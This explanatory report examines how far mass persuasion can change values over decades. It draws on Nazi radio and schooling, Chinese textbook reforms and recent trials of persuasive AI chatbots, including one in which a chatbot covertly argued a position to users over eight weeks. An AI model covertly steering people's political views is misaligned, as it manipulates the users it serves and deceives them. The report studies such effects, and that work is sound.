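# How much lasting value change mass persuasion can produce

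## Values, attitudes and how changes in them are measured

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people think, want or do by sending them messages. Governments have tried it through textbooks, radio and film. Political campaigns use advertising and doorstep visits, and AI companies now run chatbots that talk with millions of people a day. Most of these efforts aim at something narrow, such as a vote or a purchase, but some aim to change values. Values are lasting, general standards of what matters or is right, such as equality or obedience, and they guide many separate opinions.

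Nobody has tested how much a population's values would change over thirty years if one actor controlled the messages it received. AI has made the question more pressing. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI-driven persuasion, warned that highly persuasive systems could contribute to people losing control of their own future. The available evidence comes from a few regimes that controlled schooling or broadcasting, some accidental differences in radio reception, and many trials that lasted minutes or weeks. These sources use different outcomes, scales and comparison groups, so comparing them takes some groundwork.

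### What counts as a value

A father who thinks that children from strict schools earn more later in life holds a belief, a view about what is true. His support for a bill to bring back school uniforms is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, while voting for the bill is behaviour. His attitude may come from the value he places on obedience, which also affects his opinions on policing, religion and how his daughter speaks to him. Everyone in his town expects children to call adults "sir", and he goes along with this whether or not he cares about it. That expectation is a social norm, which *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* defines as a standard of typical or desirable behaviour.

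According to the same article, people's impressions of what others do are rarely accurate, and these impressions guide their own behavior. A broadcaster could therefore change how people behave by changing what they think is normal, without changing their values.

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, lists the features that distinguish values. Three matter here: values apply across situations, people use them as standards for judging actions and policies, and people rank them against one another. Almost everyone approves of both security and freedom, but people differ in which they give up when the two conflict, so a change in values is mostly a change in how people rank them.

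Even so, survey researchers usually ask about attitudes rather than values. Schwartz, writing while the European Social Survey was being planned, attributed this partly to the lack of a comprehensive theory of values and of a questionnaire based on one. Length is also a problem, since Schwartz's earlier questionnaire has people rate 56 values, too many for a general survey. Economists who study elections and advertising tend to measure behaviour instead, because votes and sales are recorded.

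Inferring people's values from their attitudes is, in Schwartz's word, "hazardous", because different values can produce the same answer. Someone who puts free speech first may value tolerance, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Answers also change with circumstances. In a widely used four-item test of "materialist" values, replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changes how many people count as materialists. People can also share a value but disagree about what it requires. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe research in which some people connected equality with equal pay for women and men, others with treating all their children alike, and others with ending racism. A persuader could change those connections without making anyone care more or less about equality.

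A lasting shift across many related opinions is much stronger evidence of value change than a shift on a single policy. Experiments reviewed by Hanel and colleagues found that changing one value shifts related values in the same direction and opposing values in the other. If a regime had taught a generation to value obedience, one would expect that generation's views on schooling, policing, religion and dissent all to change, and to stay changed after the controversies of the day had passed.

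As a rule of thumb, a campaign that can barely change a loosely held opinion probably cannot change a value, because adult values are so stable. But the rule may not always hold. In one experiment that Hanel and colleagues describe, an attack on the value of equality changed attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did, possibly because people seldom hear their values questioned and have few defences ready.

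Behaviour is also an unreliable measure of value change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 versions of a persuasive AI conversation and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much each version increased support for a petition and how much it increased signing. With only 15 versions, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, which suggests that much of the effect came from mobilizing supporters rather than changing minds.

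### How large is a change?

Studies use scales of different lengths, so researchers usually make results comparable by dividing the average shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, for example, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured support for a universal basic income on a five-point scale, where one SD was about 1.4 points. One openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.49 points, or 0.36 SD.

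Suppose opinion in a population follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) from strongest opposition to strongest support, with half the people on each side of the line between No and Yes. If everyone moves 0.36 SD towards Yes, those who were less than 0.36 SD short of the line cross it. They make up 14% of the population, so the even split becomes about 64 to 36. The same shift changes fewer people's answers where opinion is already lopsided, because fewer people are near the line.

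| Shift | Support starting at 20% | Support starting at 50% | Support starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 23% | 54% | 83% |
| 0.2 SD | 26% | 58% | 85% |
| 0.36 SD | 32% | 64% | 89% |
| 0.5 SD | 37% | 69% | 91% |
| 1 SD | 56% | 84% | 97% |

These conversions are approximate because real answers do not follow a normal curve exactly. Velez and colleagues reported that their 0.36 SD shift equalled 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of one question, where the normal curve gives 14. They counted neutral answers as No, and a plausible explanation for the gap is that many people were just below the cutoff for Yes. An average shift of 0.36 SD could also mean either that everyone moved slightly or that a minority changed their minds completely.

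For votes, purchases and other yes-or-no outcomes, economists often use the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message, and not already acting as it asks, whom it moves to do so. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the formula:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group that do what the message asks.
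- eT and eC are the shares of each group that receive the message.
- y0 is the share that would do it if there were no message at all.

In an invented example, a radio station promotes a referendum proposal in one set of towns and cannot reach another set. Support is 44% in the first set and 40% in the second. Half the people in the first set listen and nobody in the second does. Without the broadcasts, 40% would have supported the proposal. The formula gives 100 × 0.04/0.50 × 1/0.60, or about 13%. Equivalently, of every 100 people in the broadcast towns, 50 listen, about 30 of those 50 did not already support the proposal, and 4 of those 30 came to support it.

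A small gap can therefore imply a high persuasion rate. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If it reached only 10% of voters, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. Errors in measuring exposure also change the rate. If only a quarter of the invented towns had listened, the 13% would become 27%. When studies do not record exposure, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the treatment group got the message and nobody in the control group did, which makes the result a lower bound. They also warn that the rate depends on the message, the audience and its prior beliefs, and that it describes the average effect of a campaign, not the effect of adding more of it. A rate measured over ten weeks therefore should not be multiplied to estimate the effect of thirty years of persuasion.

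Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, point out a deeper problem with the formula, which divides an effect on the people whose exposure changed by the share of unconvinced people in the whole population. That works if listeners resemble everyone else. Suppose instead that all 50 listeners in the invented towns had been opponents and that 35 of them were persuaded. The true rate among listeners would be 70%, but the formula gives 117%. The published version of the paper concludes that the common measure often overstates the real rate. Jun and Lee prefer to report a range. For the original example, their method gives a rate for the whole population of between 7% and 90%, because nobody knows how the half that never tuned in would have reacted.

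Even that range holds only if there is no backlash, meaning movement away from the position a message promotes. Where there is backlash, gains and losses offset each other, and the formula gives only the difference.

### Three ways to find a comparison group

To use any of these measures, researchers must estimate what people would have thought without the message. In a randomized trial, they assign the message at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. This is the most trustworthy design, but it is usually limited in scale. Researchers can randomize a conversation or a few weeks of chatbot use, often with paid volunteers who know they are in a study, but they cannot randomize influences that last a whole childhood.

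A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or geography in place of random assignment. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in the working-paper version of *Persuasion*, describe a study of the American channel Fox News, which cable companies added in some towns and not others between 1996 and 2000. The study has to show that, after adjusting for known differences between the towns, it was largely a matter of chance which ones got the channel. Natural experiments can cover millions of people over several years, but readers have to accept that exposure was close to random, and researchers often do not know who received the message.

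Schooling is well suited to comparisons between cohorts, which are groups of people born, or starting school, in the same period. If a new textbook arrives in 2006, researchers can compare pupils who started that year with those who started in 2005. However, the two groups were also different ages when other events happened, which could affect their attitudes too. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by studying a Chinese reform that reached different provinces in different years. Suppose that between two successive school years, trust in officials rises by 6 points in a province that has just switched textbooks and by 2 points in a province that has not. Researchers would treat the 2 points as change that would have happened anyway and attribute the remaining 4 to the textbooks.

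This removes fixed differences between provinces and nationwide differences between year groups, but not the effects of a local event that affected one year group and not the one before. The order in which provinces switched was also not random, because each switched once it had trained its teachers and prepared materials.

All three designs compare people a message reached with people it did not reach, so they tend to miss effects shared by both groups. If listeners repeat a broadcast to neighbours who have no radio, the neighbours' attitudes change too and the measured difference shrinks. This could matter a good deal over thirty years, because people also pick up values from family and friends.

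### Sending a message and getting it accepted

In most field studies, many people in the treatment group never receive the message, so researchers can report two effects. The effect of assignment compares everyone the researchers meant to reach with everyone in the control group. The effect of receipt covers only those who received the message because of their assignment. Simply comparing people who listened with people who did not can mislead because, as EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains, those who depart from their assignment are probably not a random subset.

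The standard solution is to divide the assignment effect by the difference in exposure. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, assignment to a chatbot that covertly argued a position moved attitudes by 0.034 SD. Assignment raised the share of people who encountered such an argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect of encountering one was about twice as large, 0.068 SD. This calculation assumes that assignment affects people only through the message. A company that alters its chatbot gets the smaller effect across its users, while the larger effect indicates what it might gain if the message reached more of them.

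*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) builds on the political scientist John Zaller's account of persuasion, in which a person must first receive a message and then accept it. The two rates multiply, so an argument that convinces one in ten of the people who hear it, but reaches only one in twenty, convinces 0.5% of the population. Most research on AI persuasion measures acceptance alone, because participants have to sit through the message. In ordinary life people avoid political content. Those who seek it out are the easiest to reach, but they tend to have the firmest opinions and so are harder to persuade than anyone else.

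### Communication alone

DellaVigna and Gentzkow count only messages as persuasion, which leaves out payment and coercion. "Communication alone" is slightly stricter and means influence through words, images and sound, without force, payment, legal power or control of schools and other institutions.

Few of the large historical cases meet this standard. A state school delivers messages, but the law makes children attend, examinations reward the approved answer, and an authoritarian government can keep rival views out of the classroom. Changes in schooling also tend to coincide with other political and economic changes, which is why Cantoni and colleagues thought earlier evidence on indoctrination (sustained, one-sided teaching of a doctrine) was so hard to interpret. Their design deals with this problem of timing, but pupils with the old and new textbooks all lived under the same government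 and sat compulsory examinations. The comparison therefore measures the effect of changing the textbook within that system. The same text might have less effect in a country where pupils could ignore it.

The thirty-year question also mixes communication with control over what else people hear. To control which messages a population receives, an actor has to send its own and keep others out, and keeping others out takes ownership, legal power or force. An AI optimizer, a system that selects and adjusts its messages to produce a chosen change in people, can send messages by communication alone, but it can't keep others out that way. The people it talks to would still hear from their parents, their friends and its rivals.

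## Radio and schooling in Nazi Germany

After coming to power in 1933, the Nazis took over the radio stations, rewrote school lessons and prosecuted people who listened to foreign broadcasts. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the party could not have taken power, or used it as it had, without radio. Some historians have agreed, while others think later writers took his boasts too seriously.

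Economists have since measured parts of the effect. One group studied how radio changed adults' behavior between 1929 and the early 1940s. Another used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to study the lasting effects of growing up under the Nazis.

### A radio network that changed sides

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used two abrupt changes in what German radio broadcast. A regulation had kept politics off the air since 1926. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organized a referendum against paying First World War reparations, and the government responded by putting political news and its own speakers on the radio, while giving Nazi politicians almost no airtime. Then, on 30 January 1933, President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, and the Nazis gained control of the stations. Nazi politicians had spoken on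 the radio four times in the previous ten years, but they spoke 28 times in the five-week campaign for the March 1933 election. Hitler made 16 of those appearances.

To work out who could hear the broadcasts, Adena and colleagues calculated the signal strength in each of 958 districts from the transmitters' position and power and the shape of the land. Districts with a stronger signal had more radio subscriptions. However, the transmitters stood near big cities, whose residents differed from villagers in ways that also affected their votes. The researchers therefore compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, occupations, religion, unemployment and the results of the 1924 elections, when hardly anyone had a radio.

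Some differences between districts surely remained, but the changes in broadcast content help rule out some of them as explanations. Suppose districts with good reception had more newspaper readers, and newspaper readers disliked the Nazis. That could explain why the Nazi vote grew slowly there in 1930, but not why it grew quickly there in 1933. A rival explanation needs a cause whose effect reversed when the broadcasts did. The Nazi terror of February 1933 is one candidate, if it was heavier near transmitters.

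Two further checks support the radio explanation. Signal strength was unrelated to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio carried no politics. The reversal also appears when the researchers use the 1928 signal for both later elections, so new transmitters do not account for it.

The effects on votes were moderate. Take two districts that differed by 8 predicted subscriptions per 100 households, which was about one SD. Between 1928 and 1930 the Nazi vote rose by 1.8 percentage points less in the better-connected district. Between November 1932 and March 1933 it rose by about 1 point more. From these figures Adena and colleagues estimate what would have happened with no radio at all:

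| Election | Actual Nazi vote | Estimate without radio | Effect of radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | 18.2% | 22.3% | 4.1 points fewer |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 41.0% | 2.9 points more |

Both estimates extrapolate beyond the data, because every district had more than 4 subscriptions per 100 households in 1931. The 1933 figure is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range from roughly zero to 6 points. And it reflects the whole change from anti-Nazi to pro-Nazi broadcasting, so some of the 2.9 points may have come from voters who no longer heard the other side rather than voters won over by Hitler's speeches.

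If four voters listened to each subscribed set, the persuasion rates were 36.8% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazi broadcasts in 1933. The Nazis were at a disadvantage because they had only five weeks and aimed their campaign at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. They also had the harder task, because they needed listeners to vote for them, while the government's broadcasts against extremists could succeed even if listeners stayed at home.

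Five weeks of Nazi broadcasts reversed the direction of an effect that more than three years of government broadcasts had produced. If the earlier broadcasts had given listeners a lasting commitment to democracy, that commitment would probably have held up better.

### Hitler's speeches

The Nazis had no access to radio before 1933, so they relied on rallies. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a combined attendance of at least 4.5 million. Hitler used aircraft and loudspeakers to reach more people than any rival, so one would expect his speeches to move voters if any campaigner's could.

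Hitler tended to choose places with many voters for his speeches. Selb and Munzert therefore matched each county within ten kilometres of a speech to one that Hitler had been about equally likely to visit but did not. They judged this likelihood from factors including the size of the electorate, earlier results, the distance to an airfield and Goebbels's speaking schedule. They excluded counties close to a speech from the comparison group, since people there might have travelled to hear it. Then they compared how the vote changed in the two groups from one election to the next.

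Most of the estimated effects were smaller than 1% of the electorate in either direction, and few differed clearly from zero. Larger crowds and repeated visits made no noticeable difference. The clearest result in 1930 was a 2.4-point fall in turnout in the places Hitler visited, which seems to have hurt mainly the Communists. Selb and Munzert suspect that Nazi violence around the rallies kept opponents at home, which would mean the fall in turnout was not due to persuasion.

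The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. Hindenburg, the incumbent, limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself. Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. According to the science news site IFLScience, the speeches gained him one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies. Hindenburg still won by 53% to 37%.

The comparison measures only what a visit from Hitler added, because the counties he skipped also had Nazi posters, newspapers and local speakers. It doesn't show that Nazi campaigning as a whole was useless. People who already supported the party were probably also the most likely to attend. Still, the result counts against the idea that a gifted speaker can talk a population into almost anything. The speeches had a detectable effect in the one election where the other side barely campaigned, but a single election is weak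 evidence for a general rule about how competition affects persuasion.

### Denunciations, letters and places where propaganda backfired

German elections no longer revealed much about opinion after March 1933, so Adena and colleagues looked at other behavior, including joining the Nazi party. Radio reception had made no detectable difference to joining in 1932. Between February and May 1933, more people joined where reception was good, and the researchers attribute 58% of the new members to radio. Radio accounted for only about 7% of the Nazi vote that March. But joining was not always a sign of conviction, because the party had just taken over the state and membership could help a career. So many people applied that the party stopped accepting new members in May.

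To measure antisemitism in the later 1930s, the researchers used the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942 and the number of antisemitic letters residents sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. They treated deportations in those years as a sign of local hostility because the police relied heavily on denunciations by neighbours. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. In an average city this meant two or three more people deported and about 0.4 more letters, from a base of 1.8. Radio had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938, which party officials largely organized.

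These averages combine very different results across cities. During the Black Death, around 1349, people in many German towns attacked or killed their Jewish neighbours, and hostility to Jews seems to have persisted in some of those places ever since. Adena and colleagues used those pogroms as a marker of long-standing antisemitism in about 300 cities that had Jewish residents at the time. Their coefficients imply that a radio signal one standard deviation stronger went with roughly 15% more deportations and letters in cities that had had a pogrom, but with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters in cities that had not.

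The researchers attribute this backlash to what listeners learned about the government from its broadcasts. Someone who had grown up on friendly terms with Jewish neighbours would know that the stories of a Jewish conspiracy were false, and might conclude that the regime was dangerous. They might then be less willing to inform on anyone, and perhaps more willing to hide people. The point about hiding is a guess, because the data contain no direct evidence of it.

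Adena and colleagues also conclude from the reversal that at least part of radio's effect came from changing what listeners thought. Propaganda can also alter behaviour without persuading anyone. For example, a shopkeeper who has always disliked Jews but kept quiet about it may hear the radio call for boycotts and learn that the authorities will welcome a denunciation and that other people may think the same way. This effect, which economists call coordination, could make denunciations more common, or leave them unchanged where nobody wanted to denounce anyone, but it should not make them rarer, so it would not explain the reversal.

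That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is strongest in the cities where the broadcasts backfired. In the other cities, the increase could have come mostly from people who already hated Jews and now felt free to act. Officials may also have responded to radio. A working paper on Stalin's Soviet Union links a one-standard-deviation increase in radio signal strength to about 40% more political arrests, according to the abstract in Gehlbach's *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*. If broadcasts can increase police activity, deportations are a doubtful measure of public opinion. Letters to a newspaper are a better measure, but very few people wrote them.

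The evidence for a backlash rests on a single, rather distant measure. Whether a medieval town had a pogrom depended partly on whether its rulers protected the Jews, not just on how the townspeople felt. When the researchers used a more recent marker, the 1924 vote for a party allied with the banned Nazis, they found that radio increased deportations about twice as much where that vote was one standard deviation above average. Where the vote was lowest, they typically found no effect rather than a reversal. So there is fairly good evidence that Nazi radio worked better on audiences that were already prejudiced, but weaker evidence that it backfired on others.

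### Germans surveyed half a century later

Children had less to compare the propaganda with. Schools taught racial ideology in every subject, and the Hitler Youth, which young people had to join, continued the lessons after school. Race took up 45 of the 105 pages in its official handbook. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) reproduces an arithmetic exercise that gave the total population and the number of Jews, whom it called "aliens", and had pupils work out the percentage.

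*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examines how much of this lasted, using a national survey that asked Germans seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. People answered on a scale from 1 to 7, which the researchers arranged so that 7 was always the most hostile answer. They included only people whose parents and grandparents were German.

They used two measures. The first was a person's average answer to all seven questions, which covered matters such as equal rights and having a Jewish neighbour. The second picked out "committed" antisemites, who answered 6 or 7 to each of three questions:

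- Is the influence of Jews in the world too great?
- Do Jews share the blame for having been persecuted?
- Do Jews try to make money out of having been victims?

This is a strict test. Someone who answered 7, 7 and 5 would not count.

People born in the 1930s were more antisemitic on both measures. In the other cohorts, 3.6% were committed antisemites. After adjusting for education, sex, views of the economy and a few other factors, Voigtländer and Voth found that the share was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s, which would put it at about 9.4%. Their average answer was 0.35 points more hostile than the average of 3.15 for everyone else.

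| Comparison | Extra committed antisemites | Shift in average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1930–39, against all other cohorts | 5.8 points | 0.35 |
| Born 1930–39, against others born before 1950 | 3.9 points | 0.20 |
| Born 1920–39, against all other cohorts | 4.4 points | 0.37 |

The estimates are smaller when the comparison covers only people born before 1950. Germans born later tend to be less antisemitic, so including people born in the 1960s and 1970s makes any older cohort look more antisemitic by comparison. The narrower comparison removes much of this problem, but its unexposed group includes people born in the 1920s, many of whom also went to Nazi schools. The effect of a Nazi childhood could therefore be larger than the estimate in the second row, though probably not as large as the one in the first.

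The shift of 0.35 points on a seven-point scale was roughly 0.3 SD, since the paper's figures imply that one SD was about 1.15 points. That is slightly less than Velez and colleagues got from one openly persuasive chatbot conversation about basic income. But the German gap was still there more than fifty years after the regime fell, and it concerned a subject on which postwar Germany had taught the opposite.

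It also changed the number of extremists much more than it changed the average. In a bell curve, people thin out quickly towards the ends, so there are many more people just short of an extreme cutoff than beyond it, and a small shift moves them past it. The table shows what a uniform shift of 0.3 SD does to groups of different sizes.

| Share beyond the cutoff before the shift | Share after the shift | Growth |
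|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 times |
| 3.6% | 6.7% | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 times |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 2.6 times |

The actual increase in committed antisemites, from 3.6% to about 9.4%, was larger than this simple model predicts. A likely reason is that Nazi teaching did not shift everyone equally, though an exact match was not expected because the strict measure uses only three of the seven questions. If the comparison group is limited to people born before 1950, the extreme group would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 rather than 2.6.

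Regional differences support the idea that the shifts were unequal. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively antisemitic programme competed in German elections. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) found that votes for these parties predict attitudes in the same places today. The 2015 study adds that a Nazi childhood made more difference where these parties had won more votes. The estimated excess of committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s was about 4.3 points where the parties had won no votes and about 8.3 points where they had averaged 10% of the vote.

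Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. Family influence is another possible explanation. Children had little reason to doubt what they heard from both a teacher and a grandfather, though parents who objected gave their children some protection. A former Hitler Youth leader quoted by the researchers recalled that few parents were brave enough to object. The survey did not record what respondents' parents had thought, so it cannot separate the two explanations. It also recorded where people lived in 1996 or 2006, and many had gone to school elsewhere, which may have obscured the pattern.

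Even so, the 4.3 points matter, because a Nazi childhood was still associated with more antisemitism in towns with no record of voting for antisemitic parties. Nor was there any sign there of the backlash that radio seems to have produced in some cities. Prior prejudice made the teaching more effective but did not entirely account for its effect.

### How much of this was schooling?

Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and youth organizations more than the mass media, a view they reached by elimination. Radio subscriptions, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head varied from town to town, but none of them predicted how much more antisemitic the Nazi-era cohorts were. That left schools and the Hitler Youth, which were everywhere.

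Because Nazi schooling was the same across Germany, comparing places cannot show its effect. It also did not reach different regions in different years, as the Chinese textbooks that Cantoni and colleagues studied did. Anything else that happened to all German children of that generation would produce the same pattern in the survey.

Children born in the 1930s lived through air raids, evacuation, the deaths of fathers and brothers, defeat, hunger and foreign occupation. They also grew up in a country that was driving out and murdering its Jews, so few had Jewish classmates or neighbours who might have contradicted what they heard. *Learning to Participate in Politics* (2017) reports that the expulsion of Jewish professionals did lasting damage to the political attitudes of Germans who were at an impressionable age at the time. The study compared exposure across regions as well as cohorts,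 so its results suggest that something besides lessons also affected particular age groups.

The main results treat people born in the 1930s as one group, although their exposure to Nazi schooling varied widely. Someone born in 1930 would have started school in about 1936 and had eight or nine years of Nazi teaching, while someone born in 1939 turned six in the year the regime fell. If lessons were the main cause, the effect should shrink steadily between those two birth years. Voigtländer and Voth reply that prejudice forms early, and they cite memoirs of nationalist instruction at the age of five or six. That may be right, but the argument applies as much to childhood in Nazi Germany generally as to its schools.

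The results for people born in the 1920s, who spent their teenage years in the Hitler Youth, are harder to interpret. Their average answers were more hostile, as expected, but only the women were more likely to be committed antisemites. The researchers suggest that the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, where casualties were especially high. In support, they show that fewer men born in the 1920s survived in places with more antisemitic activity. If they are right, the most fanatical men were underrepresented in the survey, and the results for men understate the effect of indoctrination. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

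Despite these doubts, the gap between cohorts is large and statistically clear. Ordinary ageing does not easily explain it, because the share of committed antisemites was less than half as high among people born in the 1920s, who were older. It remains uncertain how much of the gap was due to teaching and how much to the war, the absence of Jews and everything else about growing up under Nazi rule.

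### Why radio mattered in one study and not in the other

Adena and colleagues found that radio increased denunciations, while Voigtländer and Voth found that it made no difference to the attitudes of people who were children at the time. Both could be right. It was adults who denounced their neighbours in 1938, and a broadcast could prompt them to do so whether or not it changed their views for long. Children heard much the same message in class every day, so a radio at home may have added little. By 1938, 65% of households also had a radio and local party branches organized group listening, which left fewer children who never heard the broadcasts.

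The two studies also give different evidence about how long the effects lasted. Radio's effect on votes changed direction within weeks when the broadcasts did. The surveys found a difference after more than half a century, but nobody asked the same questions in 1945, so the Nazi-era cohorts may once have been far more antisemitic than they were in 1996, or they may have changed very little.

It is also unclear whether what lasted was a value as this report uses the term. Hostility to Jews is an attitude to one group, although for the committed antisemites it linked several opinions and survived decades of democratic schooling, news and public disapproval. The regime also wanted obedience, militarism and a belief in racial hierarchy, and questions about Jews alone cannot show whether it instilled those.

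## School textbooks in China and Taiwan

A change of textbook under a stable government shows the effect of teaching more clearly than Nazi schooling does, because the rest of a pupil's life stays much the same. China introduced new politics textbooks in high schools between 2004 and 2010, and Taiwan introduced new history textbooks in junior high schools in 1997.

### China's new politics textbooks

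Chinese officials were open about their purpose. The education ministry wanted schools to form "a correct worldview" in students, and the head of the committee that rewrote the politics textbooks expected the new books to influence a whole generation. Cantoni and colleagues compared the old and new books and found that "democracy" appears 282 times in the new ones, up from 11, while "market economy" appears 67 times, down from 208. The new books mean democracy of the Chinese kind, and a new section distinguishes orderly political participation, under the leadership of the Communist Party, from disorderly participation. Other new passages praise state-owned companies and blame unchecked markets for inequality.

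When a province switched, only pupils starting high school that year got the new books. Pupils one year ahead kept the old ones, and the college entrance exam tested each group on its own material. The researchers compared these neighbouring year groups and subtracted the ordinary difference between them, which they measured in provinces that did not switch at that point.

Researchers emailed every undergraduate at Peking University in spring 2013, and 1,954 students, or 18.6%, completed the survey. These students had started high school between 2006 and 2009, and 13 provinces had students from both before and after the switch to new textbooks. About 94% identified the cover of the textbook they were supposed to have used. Students' attitudes had not been drifting toward the government's views before the switch, but they jumped in that direction with the first year group to get the new books.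 The reform was also meant to change how teachers taught, but students reported no clear difference in teaching, so the content of the books is the more likely cause of the shift.

Answers to most single questions about government, democracy and markets shifted by 0.1 to 0.2 SD. The table mostly shows indices that combine several questions, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors. A positive number means a shift in the direction the government wanted or, for behaviour, in the direction that fits its aims.

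| Outcome | Shift (SD) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| Seeing officials as honest and public-spirited | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Seeing China as democratic | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Doubts about unrestricted democracy | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.34 |
| Scepticism of free markets | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
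| Inclusive views of ethnic minorities | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 | −0.36 to 0.03 |
| Political activity | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.26 |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.35 |

Students' attitudes to the environment moved in the opposite direction from what the government intended, though the change could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that students saw environmental protection as competing with economic growth, which the government also promoted. The new textbooks also gave the subject little space, using the phrase "environmental protection" only four times.

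These ranges are probably somewhat too narrow, because they allow for similar answers among students from the same province and year group, but not among all students from the same province. When Cantoni and colleagues allowed for similar answers across whole provinces, the p-value for trust in officials rose from 0.006 to 0.062, and only the results on official honesty and Chinese democracy stayed below the usual 0.05 cutoff. They say this does not affect their conclusions, which seems a little generous. The general pattern is still convincing, because trust rose for all six institutions they asked about, from the central government to the police. But the true effect on trust could easily be half the estimate.

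### Opinions or exam answers?

The evidence suggests that the students were not simply repeating answers they had learned, even though Peking University admits some of the best exam-takers in China. The researchers took most of their questions from existing social surveys and asked for personal opinions, which exams did not. Students' answers about trust covered the whole scale, whereas learned answers would probably cluster around the correct one. On trust in local government, the most common answer was 3 out of 5 with either textbook, but the share answering 4 was nearly 12 percentage points higher with the new one. Students who had specialized in science showed similar effects on most outcomes, although the politics exam mattered much less for their university places.

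The new books do not appear to have made students more trusting in general. In a placebo test, the estimated effect on trust in non-governmental organizations, banks, foreign investors and people in general was almost exactly zero. The 95% range runs from about −0.18 to 0.18 SD, so a small general effect is still possible.

It is harder to rule out that students were guarding their answers. They answered in private, and many were willing to criticize, with 65% rating their trust in local government at 3 or below. Risk-averse students showed no larger effect than others. Even so, some students may have learned from the new books which opinions are respectable, and changed what they said rather than what they thought. Such a change in perceived norms could matter politically, as Cantoni and colleagues note, but it would not be persuasion in the usual sense.

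### How many students changed their minds

The median persuasion rate across the questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the outcomes had rates above 20%. The rate was 38% for trust in the central government and 47% for trust in local government. These rates are high compared with the 3% to 8% that an earlier study found for Fox News, but they need some explanation.

To calculate them, the researchers counted a student as holding the desired view if the student's answer was at or above the question's median. For local government the median was 3, the middle of the scale. The 47% therefore refers to students who answered at least 3 but would otherwise have answered 1 or 2. Many of them may have gone from distrust to indifference.

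The rates are also high partly because few students were left to persuade. About 80% of the sample rated the central government at 4 or 5. A persuasion rate of 38% among the rest implies that the new books raised the trusting share by roughly 10 percentage points.

Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, use the Chinese reform to show that one can also ask what share of the students who read the new book and gave the desired answer did so because of the book. With the rough figures above, it would be about one in eight. The other seven would have trusted the central government anyway. Jun and Lee also find that the original calculation averages the share left to persuade over all students, not just those who got the new books, which is a version of the problem they raised about the general formula.

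### An elite sample, soon after school

Peking University students are unusual in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They had learned their textbooks exceptionally well, which would make the effect larger than in the average classroom. But they also have a reputation for liberal views and criticism of the government, which should make them harder to convince. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers suggest that a less critical population might be even more susceptible. We can't tell from this sample which of these traits matters more. Students with Party-member parents and students who liked foreign media responded to the textbooks about as much as the rest of the sample.

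A follow-up survey makes the low response rate less worrying. In 2014 the researchers took a paper version of the survey round the dormitories and got answers from 347 students who had ignored the first one. The results on government and markets were similar to the original ones, but those on political activity and the wisdom of ordinary voters were quite different. This is one more reason to treat the finding on the wisdom of ordinary voters as uncertain.

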